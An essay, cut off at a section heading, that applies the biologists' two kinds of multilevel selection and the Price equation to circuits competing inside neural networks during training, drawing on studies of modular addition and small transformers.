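# Multilevel Selection 1 and 2 Applied to Training Runs and Populations of AI Models

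## Two ways to count the success of a group

Multilevel selection theory deals with natural selection at more than one level of organisation at once, such as on cells and the bodies they make up, or on ants and their colonies. Biologists in this field measure a group's success in two ways. Under multilevel selection 1 (MLS1), it is the number of offspring the group's members leave, either in total or on average per member. Under multilevel selection 2 (MLS2), it is the number of new groups the group founds. The two measures often agree, but when they don't, they can lead to opposite conclusions about which group is more successful and which traits will spread.

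Artificial neural networks also have parts within wholes. Training changes a network's parts in many small steps, and the companies that train networks keep some of the resulting models, discard others and build their next models from the ones they keep. People loosely call both processes selection. Few authors have asked whether either is one of the biologists' two kinds of selection, and if so which, so most of the answer has to come from the biological definitions and a few facts about how training works.

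### What selection requires

The most cited summary of what natural selection requires is from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, whose *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ (variation), individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents resemble their offspring in how much each contributes to future generations (heritable fitness). The population will change while all three hold.

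Lewontin deliberately left genes and organisms out of the list. If "individual" is replaced with "population", the same principles describe one population growing at the expense of others in its species. He went through the levels in turn, starting with molecules, which can undergo selection without any organism. In a test tube that contains a copying enzyme and the right raw materials, RNA molecules multiply, and copying mistakes produce mutants. When experimenters added a chemical that interferes with copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute.

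Selection at one level can also oppose selection at another. Lewontin's example is the mould *Aspergillus*. In a mixed mould, a mutant particle in the cell fluid multiplies by suppressing its normal counterpart. But a mould with only mutant particles dies, so selection among whole moulds favours the normal kind, and the two pressures balance. He also found a case in mice with three levels of selection. A gene gets into more than its share of the sperm, but it kills or sterilises mice with two copies, and it can wipe out a small population in which every mouse ends up with two.

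The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith corrected Lewontin's third principle in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), pointing out that the trait has to be heritable but fitness does not. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller on average even if height does not affect anyone's reproduction from then on. Parents and offspring do not have to resemble each other closely, either. Given the other conditions, a parent and its offspring only need to be more alike than two individuals picked at random from different generations.

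Three of his other remarks apply to machines, though he was not writing about them. He regards culling alone, where some individuals die and none reproduce, as only part of evolution by natural selection. He allows that selection can work on variation that is already biased towards improvement, though it may then explain less of the result. He also holds that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. By these definitions, a process can count as selection even if a human does the choosing or a method steers each change in a useful direction, but a process that discards things without making new ones is not the whole of evolution by natural selection.

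Counting offspring also doesn't account for how quickly they are produced, and neither would counting offspring groups. In one of Godfrey-Smith's cases, every individual splits into two, but type A does so after one day and type B after two. Each individual has the same number of offspring, yet type A takes over because it multiplies by 2 each day and type B by only about 1.41.

### Particles and collectives

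By the 1980s, researchers in two traditions had applied these principles above the level of the organism. Those who studied group selection asked how the kind of group an animal lives in affects its own reproduction. Those who studied species selection asked why some species die out early while others split into many daughter species. In 1988 the biologists John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler argued that the two traditions' researchers were measuring different things, and named the approaches multilevel selection 1 and 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) includes a passage in which they blame the failure to keep the two aims apart for "needless controversy". In their view, each approach describes one aspect of any situation with selection at several levels and suits different questions, and they did not rank one above the other.

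The philosopher Samir Okasha treated the distinction most fully in his 2006 book, *Evolution and the Levels of Selection*. His terms don't specify what the levels are. A particle is a lower-level unit, such as a cell, and a collective is the higher-level unit that particles make up, such as a body.

In MLS1 the biologist tracks the particles, and collectives are only part of the particles' environment, as climate or food supply would be. Particles do better in some collectives than in others, but the collectives need not have offspring. They could dissolve every season and form again from particles that had not lived together before. In MLS2 the biologist tracks both levels, each with its own births and deaths. Lewontin's conditions must then hold for the collectives themselves: collectives must differ, they must found new collectives at different rates, and daughter collectives must resemble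 their parents. MLS2 therefore requires more than MLS1, because there must be a fact about which collective descended from which.

The two counts can rank the same groups differently, as an example with invented numbers shows. Group A has 4 members, which produce 12 offspring that all live in one new group. Group B also has 4 members, which produce 8 offspring that live in two new groups of 4. Group A is fitter under MLS1, which counts offspring per member (3 against 2), but group B is fitter under MLS2, which counts daughter groups (two against one).

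The disagreement can persist over time. If A's descendants keep tripling without ever splitting, and each of B's groups keeps splitting into two groups of 4, then after three generations A has 108 descendants in a single group and B has 32 in eight groups. A then accounts for 77% of the individuals and B for 89% of the groups. This can only continue if a group can grow without limit and without any disadvantage from its size, which is rare in biology. Partly for that reason, some philosophers hold that the distinction is only a choice of description.

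### The Price equation in two versions

Biologists usually state both kinds of selection with a formula from George Price, who published it in the early 1970s. It is an identity, a piece of bookkeeping that holds for any two populations where one descends from the other. The derivation in Frank (2018), in *The Price Equation Program*, takes only a few steps. Let *q* be the share of a population that belongs to some type and *z* the value of a trait in that type. The average of the trait is the sum of *q* × *z* over all types. An average of this sort can change in two ways. The shares can change while the values stay put, or the values can change. Write *w* for the relative fitness of a type, meaning its new share divided by its old one, and the total change is

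Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

The bar marks an average, Δ means "change in", and E is the average over the population. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when types with high values of the trait tend to have high fitness, negative when they tend to have low fitness, and zero when there is no linear relationship. The first term is the change due to selection, and the second is the change between parents and offspring, weighted by the number of offspring. If *z* is the frequency of some kind of individual within a group and *w* is the fitness of the group, then on Frank's reading the first term is selection between groups and the second is selection within them.

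For MLS1 it helps to write the second part out in terms of particles. Number the collectives with *k* and the particles inside each with *j*, and suppose for simplicity that the collectives are equally large at the start and that particles copy themselves exactly. Then

Δz̄ = Cov(*W*ₖ, *Z*ₖ) + E[Covₖ(*w*ₖⱼ, *z*ₖⱼ)]

In words, the change in the average trait equals the covariance of collective fitness and collective trait, plus the average covariance of particle fitness and particle trait within collectives. *z*ₖⱼ is the trait of one particle, and *Z*ₖ is the average trait in its collective. The fitness *w*ₖⱼ is the particle's number of offspring divided by the average for the whole population, and *W*ₖ is the average of those values across the collective. This is an MLS1 equation because a collective's fitness is defined entirely by the fitness of its particles.

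Suppose a population has two groups, made up of altruists (trait value 1), which help everybody in their group at a cost to themselves, and selfish individuals (trait value 0), which accept the help and give none. The first group has three altruists, which leave 3 offspring each, and one selfish member, which leaves 4. The second group has one altruist, which leaves 1 offspring, and three selfish members, which leave 2 each. In both groups, altruists leave fewer offspring than the selfish members do. But across the population, altruists make up 4 of the 8 parents and 10 of the 20 offspring, so their share stays at one half. The equation's two terms cancel: the between-group term is +0.075, because the group with more altruists has more offspring, and the within-group term is −0.075, because altruists are outreproduced in each group.

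The MLS2 version has the general form of the Price equation again, with whole collectives as the population:

ΔZ̄ = Cov(*Y*ₖ, *Z*ₖ) + E(*Y*ₖ Δ*Z*ₖ)

In MLS2, *Y*ₖ is the number of daughter collectives that collective *k* founds, divided by the average number. The covariance is positive if collectives with more of the trait found more daughter collectives. The other term is the transmission bias, where Δ*Z*ₖ is the difference between the average trait in the daughters and in their parent. Only this term includes the effects of what happens among the particles inside a collective, and it combines them into a single number. Following the particles as well requires a second Price equation inside each collective, which uses particle fitness. MLS2 therefore has two equations and two kinds of fitness, while MLS1 has one of each.

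The left-hand sides also differ, because the average is over individuals in MLS1 and over groups in MLS2. Suppose that in the earlier example every member of group B has a trait that nobody in group A has, such as a tendency to split off. After one round of reproduction, the trait's frequency among individuals falls from 4 in 8 to 8 in 20, a change of −0.10, while its frequency among groups rises from one in two to two in three, a change of about +0.17. The within-group term and the transmission bias are both zero, because neither group is mixed and offspring copy their parents.

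Such reversals are not typical. In *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model* (2022), the biologist Rutger Hermsen applied both MLS1 and MLS2 to the same computer simulation, in which altruistic and selfish individuals moved, bred and died along a line. Altruists helped whoever was near, while competition for food reached four times as far. The program did not define any groups, but dense colonies formed. They split in two when they grew, and they died out when selfish mutants took them over and a more altruistic neighbouring colony crowded them. Software tracked the colonies' births and deaths, which an MLS2 count requires and most data sets lack.

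Hermsen divided the run into 2,000 intervals of 80 generations each and analyzed the last 1,000, after the level of altruism had settled.

| Version | Part of the change | Average per interval | Usual sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLS1 | Selection among colonies | +0.00042 | Positive in 98.7% of intervals |
| MLS1 | Selection within colonies | −0.00038 | Negative in 97.6% |
| MLS2 | Selection of colonies | +0.00047 | Positive in 82.2% |
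| MLS2 | Transmission bias | −0.00046 | Negative in 97.5% |

MLS1 and MLS2 give much the same result here, with altruism declining inside colonies and selection between colonies favoring it. But in about a sixth of the intervals no colony divided or died, so colony-level selection was exactly zero under MLS2, while under MLS1 colonies could still differ in how many offspring their members had. Hermsen split the MLS2 term further and found that altruistic colonies gained by dividing more often and by dying less often, with dying less often contributing about twice as much. He also warns against interpreting the transmission bias as selection inside colonies, since other forces such as mutation can contribute to it.

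### Direct selection and by-products

The Price equation describes change without identifying its causes, so a positive covariance between groups does not show that selection acted on the groups. Okasha made this objection in his book, using an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, according to *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In the example, a population has two types of individual, here called A and B, and is divided into two groups. An A always leaves 3 offspring and a B always leaves 2, whichever group it is in. One group has three As and one B, and the other has one A and three Bs. The first group averages 2.75 offspring per member and the second 2.25, only because the first has more As.

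With these figures, the MLS1 equation gives a rise of 0.10 in the share of As, of which 0.025 is in the between-group term. If the types live apart, with four As in one group and four Bs in the other, the whole 0.10 is in that term. Yet moving an individual from one group to the other would not change how many offspring it has. All the selection is on individuals, and the first group's success is a cross-level by-product, meaning a link between trait and fitness at one level that is only a side effect of selection at another.

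Direct selection at the group level requires that the group itself make a difference. The altruists pass that test. A selfish individual leaves 4 offspring in the altruistic group and 2 in the other, with nothing about the individual changed. Heisler and Damuth had adopted a statistical method for such cases in 1987, contextual analysis, which predicts an individual's fitness from its own trait and from its group's average trait together. For the altruists the fitted formula is

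offspring = 1 − (own altruism) + 4 × (group's average altruism)

so that altruism costs its bearer one offspring, and a fully altruistic group is worth four more to every member than a fully selfish one. For types A and B the formula is 2 plus 1 for being an A, and the group's average drops out. A weight of zero on the group, once the individual's own trait is in the formula, is the mark of a by-product. (It fails where the types live completely apart, because own trait and group average are then the same number and no statistics can separate them.) Biologists have not settled on one method as the right measure of group selection. Hermsen uses the two Price versions as descriptive statistics and leaves the dispute alone, which seems the sensible use of them.

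Selection can act directly at some level without giving the things at that level a design. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article treats inferring design from selection as the most common mistake in reading such models. Its example is the peppered moth. Dark moths became more frequent than pale ones when conditions changed, but dark moths had been there all along and no new mechanism appeared. In Darwin's finches, by contrast, selection accumulated changes until it produced beaks of a shape that no ancestor had. A covariance term can be large whether selection chooses among existing variants or builds something new by accumulating changes.

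### Networks, training runs and checkpoints

A neural network turns input numbers, such as a coded stretch of text, into output numbers by multiplying and adding through many layers. In a language model, the outputs are the probabilities of each possible next word or piece of a word. The adjustable numbers in this arithmetic, most of them multipliers, are the network's weights. A large model has billions of them, and together with the fixed layout of the layers they determine what it does with any input. Before training, the weights are mostly random and the output is noise.

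To train the network, developers need a score. The loss is a number that measures how far the output is from the wanted output on a batch of examples, and lower is better. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for every weight, that is, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone went up a little. A gradient update changes all the trainable weights at once, each by a small step against its slope:

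new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Suppose a network has one weight, equal to 2. It multiplies an input of 2 by the weight and outputs 4, but the right answer is 6. If the loss is the squared error, the loss is 4 and its slope with respect to the weight is −8. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises to 2.4, the output rises to 4.8, and the loss falls to 1.44. The new weight overwrites the old one. In a real network, each update changes billions of weights at once, and the developers repeat the process with fresh examples many thousands of times. A training run is the whole sequence, from the starting weights to the last update.

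Nobody writes the resulting computations by hand, but researchers can sometimes identify them afterwards. A circuit is a set of weights that carries out an identifiable computation. For example, a circuit found in many language models detects an earlier appearance of the current word and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Unlike cells, circuits have no physical boundaries. One weight can belong to several circuits, and where a circuit ends depends partly on who draws the boundary.

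During a training run, developers periodically save a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint. Each checkpoint is a complete network that they can test, release, or train further. Two runs that start from the same checkpoint but use different data produce two different networks with a common ancestor. Developers compare checkpoints and finished models on tests, keep the ones they prefer, and often build the next model from one they kept.

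Selection might therefore enter at two places: during a training run, and when developers choose among checkpoints and models. The particles and collectives have to be defined for each. During a run, the obvious candidates are circuits as particles and the network as the collective, but it is unclear what would count as a circuit's offspring when each update overwrites the previous weights. When developers choose, it is unclear whether whole networks are collectives with daughter networks to count, or merely the individuals that developers pick.

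## Training as competition among circuits

A circuit's strength is how much it adds to the network's output, and each gradient update strengthens some circuits and weakens others. Training resembles MLS1 if a gain in strength can stand in for offspring, which is disputable because nothing in a training run makes copies of itself. In this comparison, the circuits are the particles, they grow at different rates, and the network's performance comes from their combined contributions.

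Schaub made an early version of this argument in *What are Neural Networks made of?* (2019), which compares training to genetic programming. Genetic programming generates random programs, keeps those that score well and recombines their parts. In Schaub's comparison, neuron outputs are the programs. Calculating the gradient evaluates them, and the update selects the useful ones by strengthening the weights on the paths through them. Schaub offered this as a hypothesis and ran no experiments. A better argument comes from the mathematics of how a circuit's strength changes.

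### The growth law

The simplest circuit with more than one part has two weights in a row. The weight *a* multiplies the input, *b* multiplies the result, and the circuit's strength is the product *s* = *ab*. If the step size is very small, the updates blur into a continuous motion called gradient flow, in which each weight changes at a rate equal to minus its slope. Write ∂L/∂s for how fast the loss L would rise if the strength alone went up. The loss depends on the two weights only through their product, so the slope for *a* is *b* × ∂L/∂s, and the slope for *b* is *a* × ∂L/∂s. The strength then changes at the rate

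ds/dt = b × da/dt + a × db/dt = −(a² + b²) × ∂L/∂s

Two weights that start equal stay equal, because they have the same slope. In that case a² + b² is 2*ab*, or 2*s*, and the growth law is

ds/dt = −2s × ∂L/∂s

A circuit's strength grows at a rate proportional to its current value, as a population of bacteria does. The factor −2 × ∂L/∂s is the growth rate per unit of strength, which is fitness in a population that reproduces continuously.

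Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this law for networks that only multiply and add. A single circuit with a target strength follows an S-shaped curve, with a long plateau, a rapid rise, and a levelling off near the target. A population filling a habitat of limited size follows the same curve. They were studying the speed of learning, not selection.

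Competition appears once there are two circuits. Suppose the network's output should be 1. Each unit of circuit 1's strength adds 2 to the output, and each unit of circuit 2's strength adds 1, so the loss is

L = ½(1 − 2s₁ − s₂)²

If *e* stands for the remaining error, 1 − 2s₁ − s₂, the growth law gives

ds₁/dt = 4s₁e  and  ds₂/dt = 2s₂e

Circuit 1 always grows at twice the percentage rate of circuit 2, so when circuit 2 reaches *x* times its starting strength, circuit 1 reaches *x*² times its own. If both start at 0.01, the error reaches zero when 0.02x² + 0.01x = 1, at *x* ≈ 6.8. Circuit 2 stops growing near 0.07 and circuit 1 near 0.47. Although circuit 1 is only twice as useful, its share of the output rises from two thirds to about 93%.

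Circuit 2 never shrinks in this example, but it stops short of the strength of 1 it would have reached on its own. Both circuits' growth rates depend on the same error, and circuit 1 removes most of it. The circuits therefore compete indirectly, like two species that eat the same food but never meet.

The outcome depends heavily on the starting strengths:

| Circuit 1 at start | Circuit 2 at start | Circuit 1 at end | Circuit 2 at end | Circuit 1's share of output |
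|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 93% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.007 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |

When the circuits start weaker, they have more room to grow, so the result is more lopsided. A tenfold head start is enough for the less useful circuit to supply half the output.

The Price equation applies to this example if each unit of strength counts as an individual and its usefulness (2 or 1) as its trait. When both circuits start at a strength of 0.01, average usefulness rises from 1.5 to 1.87. The selection term accounts for the whole rise because neither circuit's usefulness changed. There is only one network, so there are no differences between collectives and all the selection is within a collective.

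Circuits that reduce separate errors do not compete. Saxe and colleagues found this for circuits that handle unrelated patterns in the data. Under suitable starting conditions, each circuit grows along its own S-curve, and those for stronger patterns grow faster. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) draws on the same independent S-curves. Competition therefore occurs between circuits with overlapping jobs, and a network that learns many unrelated skills may have little of it.

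The growth law also holds only if the circuit consists of two equal weights. A circuit with a single weight grows at a rate that does not depend on its current strength. For three equal weights in a row, the rate is proportional to *s* to the power 4/3, so a head start gives an even larger advantage. If the weights are unequal, a circuit can grow from zero strength. For example, if *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, the strength is zero, but a² + b² is 1, so the circuit can still grow, whereas a population of zero bacteria cannot.

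### Survival among Fourier frequencies

Researchers have looked for this kind of competition in networks that learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 59 hours, 40 + 30 = 11. Small networks often learn to place the numbers around a circle, so that adding becomes rotating. The circle's Fourier frequency determines the order of the numbers. At frequency 1, consecutive numbers are neighbours, and at frequency 5 they are five places apart. A 59-hour clock has 29 distinct circles.

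*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats these circles as species competing for limited resources. The network in the study represented each of the 59 clock numbers by an embedding, a list of 128 adjustable values, and passed two embeddings through two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The embeddings started out random, so they contained all 29 frequencies in roughly similar amounts. The researchers measured each frequency's signal (the squared size of its component in the embeddings) over 30,000 updates. Three to five circles survived, and the rest faded almost to nothing.

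Frequencies with a larger starting signal were more likely to survive training. Over 10 random embeddings with 50 trials each, the correlation between starting signal and survival rate was 0.85. The researchers then changed one frequency's signal by hand before training. The frequency almost always survived when they made its signal much larger than the others and rarely survived when they made it much smaller, so the starting signal is a cause of survival as well as a predictor.

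Frequencies whose signal held up better in the first few updates also survived more often. A simple classifier that used starting signal and early growth predicted which frequencies would survive with 83.8% accuracy. But if 3 to 5 of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that none will survive is right 83% to 90% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy means little unless the sample was more evenly split between survivors and non-survivors.

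Ding and colleagues treated embedding size as the supply of resources, and more circles survived as they increased it from 16 values to 128. The scarcity came from weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Without it, all the frequencies survived, and the network failed on sums it had not seen. As they added a little weight decay, the number of survivors gradually fell.

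The two-circuit example suggests why. Weight decay at a rate *d* subtracts 2*d* from the growth rate of every circuit:

ds₁/dt = s₁(4e − 2d)  and  ds₂/dt = s₂(2e − 2d)

Circuit 1 stops changing when the error has fallen to *d*/2. At that error circuit 2's growth rate is −*d*, so a small amount of weight decay makes it shrink towards zero when it would otherwise have stalled.

Multiplied out, the equation for circuit 1 without weight decay is ds₁/dt = 4s₁ − 8s₁² − 4s₁s₂. This has the form of the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for species that eat or compete with one another, and whose distinctive feature is terms that multiply one population by another. Ding and colleagues fitted equations of this kind to the 29 signals. The fit was almost perfect, but with more than 400 coefficients per frequency it was overfitted, and trajectories calculated from it soon became unstable.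 They dropped the products and fitted

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ αᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ

where *x* is a signal, α is the effect of one frequency on another, and *b* is a constant. This tracked the first 1,000 updates well even with most of the α set to zero. Some pairs of frequencies helped each other and others competed.

The simpler equation supports the analogy less than the paper's title suggests. In it, a frequency's growth is not proportional to its own signal, and the constant can raise a signal from zero. Signals did rise from zero in one experiment, where the network still ended up with four circles after the researchers removed every frequency except the strongest from the starting embeddings. The growth law may not apply here, since the weights started large and the training method, AdamW, rescales each weight's step. So Ding and colleagues have good evidence that starting strength affects which circles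 survive, but much weaker evidence that circles grow as replicators do.

The surviving circles also depended on each other. When the researchers removed all but one from a trained network, the network could not do the task. With two left, the loss was still high, and with three left, it was close to zero. But a network that started with only its two strongest frequencies learned the task well using just those two, so a third is not strictly necessary.

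In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this competition within single neurons. They trained a network with 512 neurons to add on a 23-hour clock, which has 11 frequencies. At the start, each neuron's weights were a mixture of all 11. By the end, one frequency dominated each neuron, and its phase (its position around the circle) in the neuron's output weights was twice its phase in the input weights. The dominant frequency was usually one that had started strong and already close to this two-to-one relation. They proved a version of this for small starting weights and a simplified type of neuron. All 11 frequencies survived in the network as a whole, because different frequencies dominated different neurons. A single neuron gives a noisy answer, and the noise cancels when the network adds up many neurons with different frequencies and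 phases.

### Rival strategies in transformers

Modular addition is very different from language. More recent experiments use small transformers, the type of network used in language models. A transformer's layers contain attention heads, which copy information between positions in the input.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer on a matching task. Each example showed two labeled pictures of handwritten characters, then a third picture of the same character as one of them, which the network had to label. Each of the 12,800 characters always had the same label in training, so two strategies worked. The context strategy is to find the matching picture in the example and copy its label. The memory strategy is to use the label the character had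 in training, but only if that label appears in the example. To find out which strategy was dominant, the researchers swapped the two labels so that the strategies gave different answers.

The context strategy appeared first. It coexisted with the memory strategy from about 3 million training examples to about 20 million, and then the memory strategy took over completely. To locate the change, Singh and colleagues put the final version of the second layer into checkpoints from earlier in the run. This made little difference to what the network did, except in checkpoints from the earliest stage of training. Only the first layer had changed. Its heads had switched from attending to the previous item to attending to their own position. Both strategies used the same second layer and competed for the heads in the first.

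Sharing helped the context strategy get started. On data that only the context strategy could solve, the network got stuck for a long time. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it a fixed second layer from a finished run, in which the memory strategy had won. They also tried second layers from a run whose data only the memory strategy could solve. These helped if they were taken between 9.8 million and 31.5 million examples into that run, but not earlier or later. Once the memory strategy had fully formed, the context strategy did not appear.

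Singh and colleagues built a small mathematical model of this competition, in which each strategy is a product of three vectors and the two strategies share two of the vectors. In the model, the strategy that is learned faster wins permanently if it is also as accurate in the long run. They tested this prediction by making the matching picture in each example identical to the third picture, which makes the context strategy more accurate. The context strategy persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer one. This successful prediction is probably the best evidence that competition is a useful way to think about training, because the other results mostly describe what had already happened.

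Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, worked out how much one circuit holds back another. They studied simplified transformers that had to complete a pair of words. An induction head, the circuit that finds an earlier appearance of a word and copies what followed it, can do this for any pair in the input. A memory circuit can do it only for common words with a fixed partner. The memory circuit forms first because it is simpler. Musat and colleagues proved that the gradient for the induction head then shrinks to a fraction

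f = r + (1 − r)v

of what it would be without the memory circuit, where *r* is the share of rare words and *v* is how often a common word appears with an unusual partner. The result is exact in the limit of a strong memory circuit and a large vocabulary. If both shares are 10%, for example, the induction head receives 19% of the gradient. This is the shrinking error of the two-circuit example again, except that the memory circuit removes the error only on the inputs it can handle.

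Musat and colleagues also trained transformers with three layers of one head each. An induction head needs heads in two different layers, so three versions were possible, and the starting weights determined which one the network learned. A version's success depended on more than its own starting weights. The version in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need a large starting weight in a rival version, the one in layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues suggest that this rival suppresses the version in layers 1 and 3, which would allow the version in layers 1 and 2 to form. Such indirect effects are familiar in ecology, but they make it hard to assign a circuit its own fitness.

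### Where one circuit ends and another begins

Counting particles requires a way to tell them apart. Ding and colleagues could list 29 circles before training started because the circles follow from the mathematics of modular addition. They acknowledge that more complex networks have no comparable list. Even with a list, what counts as surviving depends on the unit chosen. In He and colleagues' network, a frequency's weights within one neuron usually lose, but the same frequency across all 512 neurons always survives.

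Musat and colleagues have the most precise method so far. They break a transformer's weights into basic operations, such as attending to the previous position or matching a word with itself. Their smallest network has 28 of these operations, and learning concentrated on four of them, three for the induction head and one for the memory circuit. When they trained only those four, the network learned in much the same way, which is good evidence that a short list of parts can describe a training run.

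But when Musat and colleagues trained deeper networks on a task that needs two lookups in a row, the circuits included extra operations that raised accuracy slightly by reducing attention to irrelevant words. The definition of a circuit does not determine whether these operations belong to it. The method also relies on tasks in which words are largely interchangeable, unlike words in ordinary language. In *You Are What You Eat* (2025), Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues expect that what networks learn will often behave like a collection of partial programs and rules of thumb. They also point out that two networks with the same loss can compute their answers in different ways, so one cannot tell from the loss which circuits a network contains.

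### Contributions that do not add up

MLS1 also requires the particles' contributions to be additive, because a collective's fitness is the total or average of its members' fitness. Transformers fit this well in one respect, since each head adds its output to a running total. But the effects of circuits on the loss are not additive, even in the two-circuit example. At the end of training, removing circuit 1 raises the loss from 0 to 0.434 and removing circuit 2 raises it to 0.002, but removing both raises it to 0.5 rather than the sum, 0.436. The difference is small enough to ignore in this example.

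It is much larger when one part depends on another. In Singh and colleagues' network, the second layer uses the first layer's output to determine both which positions to attend to and what to copy from them. The finished network scored 98.7% on a test of the memory strategy, where guessing would score 50%. Removing the first layer's effect on which positions the second layer attends to lowered the score to 57.5%, and removing its effect on what the second layer copies lowered it to 59.3%. The two losses add up to about 81 percentage points, but the finished network scored only 48.7 points above guessing. Each part accounts for most of that gain when the other is present but adds very little without it.

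A circuit's usefulness also changes as other circuits form. Schaub noticed that a feature may be useless until the network has another to combine it with. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), a theory of two-layer networks that start with very small weights, describes such changes step by step. Inactive neurons grow separately towards whatever would best reduce the remaining error, until one becomes active. The active neurons then reduce the error together, and the error that remains determines what will be useful next. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) uses this theory to explain loss curves that fall in steps, and describes the inactive neurons as competing and the active ones as collaborating. Changing usefulness is compatible with the analogy to natural selection, because an organism's fitness also depends on which other organisms are around.

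Shared weights are a more serious problem. Suppose circuit 1 has strength s₁ = *ab* and circuit 2 has strength s₂ = *cb*, so that both use the weight *b*. Then

ds₁/dt = −(a² + b²) × ∂L/∂s₁ − ac × ∂L/∂s₂

The last term depends on the usefulness of circuit 2, not circuit 1. When circuit 2 is useful, *b* grows, which also strengthens circuit 1. If the three weights are equal and the circuits equally useful, a third of circuit 1's growth comes from the usefulness of circuit 2. Singh and colleagues' context strategy benefited in this way from parts it shared with the memory strategy. A biologist might try to avoid the overlap by choosing smaller particles, such as genes instead of organisms. The smallest particles here are single weights, which do not overlap. But a weight in a product contributes nothing without the others, so the contributions of single weights are the furthest from additive.

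## Training as the adjustment of a single network

Circuits compete inside one network, and each update changes that network in place, so an ordinary training run contains only one collective. The circuits leave no offspring, and the updates push every part of the network towards a lower loss. These are strong reasons to think that a run is not multilevel selection of either type, although the claims about offspring and a common direction need some qualification.

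### A population of one

Selection between groups requires groups that differ in both trait and fitness, as *The importance of selection at the level of the pair*, a study of wild birds, explains. A training run has one network at any time. Its relative fitness *W* is 1, because it is the whole population, and its trait *Z* equals the average trait Z̄ for the same reason. The between-collective term of the MLS1 equation is therefore

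Cov(*W*, *Z*) = (1 − 1) × (*Z* − Z̄) = 0

and the within-collective term contains all the selection there is.

The MLS2 equation gives no better result. If the updated network is called the daughter of the network before the update, every network has exactly one daughter, so the number of daughters cannot covary with anything. The whole change is then transmission bias.

Large runs use many copies of a network at once. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien et al., 2026) describes the standard method, in which the copies process different examples in parallel and the system combines their gradients to make each update. Because every copy receives the same update, the copies stay identical, and identical collectives have no covariance either.

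Selection could still occur at a single level, just as bacteria can evolve in a single flask. If circuits reproduced as bacteria do, a training run would be ordinary selection among circuits.

### Change without offspring

The comparison with a growing population counted each unit of a circuit's strength as an individual, but a weight that rises from 2 to 2.4 has not left any offspring. Counting each circuit as one individual that survives the update with a new value is equally legitimate, and it moves the change from the covariance term of the Price equation to the term for change within individuals. In the example where two circuits start at a strength of 0.01 and end at 0.47 and 0.07, both circuits now have a fitness of 1, so the covariance is zero and the rise in average strength from 0.01 to 0.27 is entirely change within individuals.

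The Price equation holds under both counts, so the choice between them has to depend on what happens in the network. The second count seems better. When a circuit's strength rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the added 0.01 is not a copy of the original 0.01. One unit of strength also can't mutate while the others stay the same, so a circuit, unlike a population of bacteria, contains no lineages that could diverge.

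### Training as development

A network in training, like an animal growing from egg to adult, changes a great deal while remaining one individual. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make this comparison in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, calling gradient descent on one system's loss "akin to the biological development of a single organism". They compare natural selection to the choices of developers, consumers and regulators, which affect whether people use, copy or ban a model.

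But Hammond and colleagues also call gradient descent the "most salient selection pressure" in the construction of today's most powerful AI systems. They define a selection pressure as any force that shapes how a system adapts to its environment, with no reference to reproduction, so gradient descent qualifies. They therefore support the comparison between training and development, but not the stronger claim that training involves no selection.

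How well the comparison fits depends on what the next generation inherits. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, separates methods that pass on only an individual's starting state from methods that also pass on what it learned. He illustrates the first kind with a simplified version of a model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan. Each individual inherits a string of 20 ones and zeros, and only one of about a million possible strings earns extra fitness. During its life, an individual tries random changes to its string. Individuals born with a string close to the fittest one find it more often and leave more copies of the string they were born with. Learning affects which individuals reproduce, but their offspring do not inherit what they learned, just as an animal's offspring do not inherit its acquired skills.

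AI developers, by contrast, normally keep the trained weights and often continue training from them. In biology this would be the inheritance of acquired characteristics. Training therefore resembles development in that a single individual changes over time, but differs in that those changes can be passed on.

### A common interest in the loss

The parts of a network also have less reason to conflict than the members of a biological group. Suppose that the step size is so small that training becomes gradient flow, and write *g*ᵢ for the slope of the loss with respect to weight *i*. The weight changes at the rate −*g*ᵢ, which changes the loss at the rate *g*ᵢ × (−*g*ᵢ). Over all the weights,

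dL/dt = −Σᵢ gᵢ²

Now divide the network into parts so that every weight belongs to exactly one part. If ∇L_c is the list of slopes for the weights in part *c*, and |∇L_c|² is the sum of their squares, then

dL/dt = −Σ_c |∇L_c|²

A square is never negative, so no part changes in a direction that raises the loss. If all of a part's slopes are zero, the part does not change.

The two circuits in the earlier example still compete, since each leaves less error for the other to remove. But the growth of either one lowers the network's loss. When both have a strength of 0.01, the growth of circuit 1 lowers the loss at a rate of 0.075 and the growth of circuit 2 lowers it at a rate of 0.019. By contrast, the selfish individuals in the example with altruists reduced their group's output as they spread, because they outreproduced the altruists whose help raised everyone's output.

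### Meiotic drive

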